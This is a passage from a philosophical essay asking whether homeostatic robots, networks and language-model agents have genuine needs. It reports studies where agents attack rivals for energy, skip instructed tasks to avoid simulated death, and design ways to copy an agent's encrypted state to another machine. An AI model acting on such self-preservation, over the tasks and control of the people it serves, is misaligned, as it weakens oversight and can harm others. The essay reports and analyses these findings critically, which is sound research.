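| Energy before eating | Energy after eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
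|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 95 | 105 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The food is the same in every row, but its value depends on the state of the animal that eats it. In this version, though, food is worth 10 to an animal at 80 and also to one at 60, which is much hungrier. The full formula covers any number of internal quantities and has two adjustable exponents:

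D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. The same food then gives a reward of 300 when the level is 80 and 700 when it is 60.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the internal state closest to its set points over time. The discount is essential because without it, an animal whose energy fell from 100 to 20 and then recovered would lose 80 and gain 80, and would end with the same total reward as one that had stayed at 100.

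They apply the theory to an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded according to the formula also learned to start warming up at the cue. The cue had become a sign of coming cold. When the cold didn't come, warming up moved the animals away from their own set point, so we can call the response a mistake without referring to anyone's purposes.

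In the simulation, however, the temperature is a number. The programmer could have called it "debt" without changing the arithmetic, and nothing breaks no matter how far it gets from its target. The theory explains how a signal's value can depend on a system's condition, but a program that uses the theory has a need only in the sense that the programmer gave a variable that label.

### Soft robots and a needy network

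In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complained that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They proposed robots whose overall goal would be to preserve themselves, and thought such robots might acquire something equivalent to feelings. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they wanted soft materials because a metal robot with a steady power supply has little reason to monitor itself, while a robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start to repair it.

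Man and Damasio expected such a robot to discover its basic goals and values for itself. That seems too strong, since the designers would still have given it the goal of self-preservation. But the designers would no longer decide what counts as damage, because whether a cut disables a soft robot depends on its body. By contrast, a programmer can change what happens at zero energy by editing a line of code.

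A robot can have a body without having real needs. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* describes a 2018 experiment in which a robot had to move between two lamps to keep its charge and temperature within limits. The researchers simulated the charge and temperature sensors, partly because they might have lost data if the battery had really gone flat. Since then, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to eating, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites further work on robots.

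Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticised earlier projects for telling systems to maintain arbitrary values that somebody had labelled "homeostatic". They tried to build a network that would suffer from its own mistakes. It sorted pictures of handwritten digits, and its internal condition was its learning rate, which sets how much each picture changes its weights. The digits 0 to 4 were supposed to lower this rate, and 5 to 9 to raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 pictures, the program did the following:

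1. It took the network's guess about the current digit and calculated the learning rate that would result from accepting that digit.
2. It simulated a round of training on recent pictures at the new rate, and another at the old rate.
3. It switched to the new rate if that gave better accuracy, and otherwise rejected the digit.

The researchers then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits, so that, for example, pictures of zeros counted as nines. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network continued to improve. A network whose learning rate changed at random performed erratically.

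It is less clear that vulnerability caused the improvement. A high learning rate is useful when labels keep changing, and the program tested two rates and kept the better one. A program that chose its rate the same way, but without treating any digit as good or bad for the network, might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't try one. They also acknowledge not comparing their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

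Another problem is that, in the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on what the network takes it to be, not on its label. Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs a drink now and then to stay at the right level of alertness. By that analogy, a person who mistook beer for coffee would become more alert. The network can end up with a learning rate that makes it learn badly, so it has a need in more than name. But the true identity of a misread digit can't harm the network, and the network never stops running.

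### A framework for machines that monitor themselves

Interoception is an organism's sensing of its own internal condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, brings together ideas for giving machines something similar. A homeostatic part keeps internal variables within limits. An allostatic part predicts threats to those variables and makes the machine more cautious before anything has gone wrong. An enactive part explores, partly to learn how the machine's own condition changes as it acts. The framework sets four requirements:

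- The machine keeps track of its own state, such as its energy or its uncertainty.
- It keeps these variables within limits when something disturbs them.
- Its uncertainty changes how it learns, explores or decides.
- It revises its subgoals when its internal state deteriorates.

One way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the reward for a task:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of internal deviations,

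where λ sets how much the machine's condition matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone can't guarantee that. With λ = 1, a task worth 10 still outweighs a deviation that costs 6. The complete design deals with this by letting the homeostatic part impose hard limits on the other two.

A program with no body could meet all four requirements, because the framework defines an interoceptive signal by its role in the system, not its physical source. An estimate of uncertainty qualifies, just as a battery's charge does. Candia-Rivera accepts this, uses "meaning" only for engineered relevance, and adds that artificial systems have no existential concern. The framework therefore describes how a machine could regulate itself, and a variable labelled as a need is enough to satisfy it.

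### Language models that have to find energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. Each energy source provided 50 units, and an agent that ran out died. Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct the agents to survive, but did tell them that an agent without energy would "die" and that agents could kill others and take their energy.

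In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. The researchers also repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
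| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The figures are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of the ordinary trials.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure to the north. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only 33.3% of trials when the path led through poison that would kill it "soon". Two other models also dropped from 100% to 33.3%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed even then. Avoiding the poison isn't clear evidence that an agent put survival first, because it might have expected to die before it reached the treasure.

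Masumori and Ikegami describe some of this behaviour as a genuine survival instinct, but they also suggest that it came from the training text. People write a great deal about staying alive, and a model trained to predict their text learns how characters in danger tend to behave. On this explanation, GPT-4o attacked because it was continuing a familiar kind of story. GPT-4o became less aggressive when told in the extra sentence that it was in a game, which seems to support this explanation, since the sentence changed the story but none of the rules about energy. Masumori and Ikegami instead conclude from this result that GPT-4o was not just playing a game strategically. But people also fight less over pretend food, so the result is consistent with both a survival instinct and a story learned from text.

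Either way, an agent's death did not affect the model. The program only stopped using the model to choose that agent's moves. The same is true in *TerraLingua* (2026), where agents also die when their energy runs out and receive reports of how much lifetime they have left.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, connected energy to the model's own computation. Each agent paid for the tokens it generated, including those it used for reasoning, at a cost of

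C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units, and a correct answer to an easy question earned 200. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some.

Hansen and colleagues instructed all the agents to stay active. When they also told each agent to maximise its own energy, one of the small models never donated or shut down. When they told the same model to maximise the group's total, it spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in 40% of runs. The energy rules were the same in both conditions, so whether this agent preserved itself depended heavily on what the researchers asked for. The researchers say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

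### Agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six language-model agents memory, internet access and a budget of real money. Every call to a language model used up some of the budget, and an agent that ran out was counted as dead. At first, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

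None of the agents earned enough to keep going on an initial balance of $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. In about twelve weeks, the agents' only independent income was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of essays by one of them. The agents did much more without being prompted after their instructions changed. The original instructions forbade them to pursue self-preservation, and the new ones described them as "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself.

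These agents are designed to depend on money, since an unpaid bill can stop them in a way that an imaginary energy score cannot. In practice, the researchers' payments have kept them running, rather than the agents' own efforts.

### What each version of the argument requires

The examples reach these grades:

| System | What happens if it neglects itself | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal with a set point | A number moves away from its target | Labelled need |
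| Robot with simulated charge and temperature | The program records a failure | Labelled need |
| Digit-sorting network | It learns badly but keeps running | Slightly more than labelled need |
| Language-model agents with an energy score | The program removes them or stops calling the model | Labelled need |
| Language-model agents with a money budget | They stop, unless the researchers pay | Working dependence in design |
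| Lamp-following robot | It stops until someone recharges it | Working dependence |
| Proposed soft robot | Damage disables it | Working dependence |

A number labelled as a need can give the same signal a different value for a system in different states, which is enough for someone who asks only for that. But it doesn't meet the requirement that a system act to keep itself in existence, because the simulated animal's program keeps running whatever the number is.

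Whether working dependence satisfies that argument depends on what "existence" means. If existing in the relevant sense means continuing to work, a robot that monitors its battery and returns to its dock in time seems to qualify. It would also do much of what Di Paolo asks for, since it detects that it is approaching a limit and turns back. But Di Paolo requires this in addition to self-production. Jonas would say that the robot, like the torpedo, still exists when its battery is flat. Birhane and McGann's idea of precariousness also concerns systems that produce themselves, and Deacon requires a system to generate the constraints that keep it going.

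None of these machines meets that standard. A soft robot that mended a cut would be repairing a factory-made body. The agents on a budget come a little closer, because they write and revise the files that specify who they are and how to act in their next session. But they don't make the language model or the computers it runs on, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents are self-producing.

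Someone who requires self-production can therefore reject all these examples. The weaker requirement of working dependence implies that the type of memory a robot uses could affect whether its internal states are about anything. Suppose the designers of the lamp-following robot move its weights to memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A flat battery would now destroy everything the robot had learned, but its network, training and movements would be the same as before. If its internal states were not about the dock already, it is hard to see how a different memory chip could make them so.

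### Backups, resets and copies

The designers could partly or wholly undo this change by saving the robot's weights on a disk in another building. If the battery then went flat, they could restore the robot, and it would lose only what it had learned since the last backup. That would be nothing if the robot no longer learns, but a month's learning if it had been learning for a month since the backup.

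Having a copy elsewhere matters less. When a bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, food is still good for each of them. If the robot had stakes of its own, it would still have them even if a thousand robots shared its weights, just as copying the weights does not erase the history that shaped them.

Resets are a stronger objection, because they let the same machine continue after a failure. But laboratories also freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and that possibility doesn't make sugar useless to a bacterium. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a terminal state as one in which an agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. By that standard, an agent that has shut down in the Energy Society is in a terminal state as long as nobody helps it, because it cannot restart itself, though a donation can still bring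 it back. Resets remove a system's need to look after itself only if somebody is guaranteed to restore it whatever it does.

Resets also let a training program use each fatal fall of a simulated robot to make the next one less likely. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so any inborn fear of heights must come from the survival of its ancestors.

For language-model agents, it is also unclear what would have to survive. Four of the six agents on a budget formed two pairs, and the agents in each pair shared a language model, so they differed mainly in their memories and the files they had written about themselves. Each session began with no memory of its own and had to read what earlier sessions had left. The agents also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine once the others had agreed that its host was dead. If an agent is its record of memories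 and files, it can survive the loss of any particular computer, and what it stands to lose depends on whether anyone keeps that record and runs it.

This makes working dependence a poor test of meaning. The lamp-following robot's states would stop being about the dock when somebody made a reliable backup, and start again when somebody deleted the backup. Requiring self-production avoids this result, because a backup doesn't affect whether a system makes its own parts. But a battery, a budget or a body that can be damaged would not be enough to meet that requirement.
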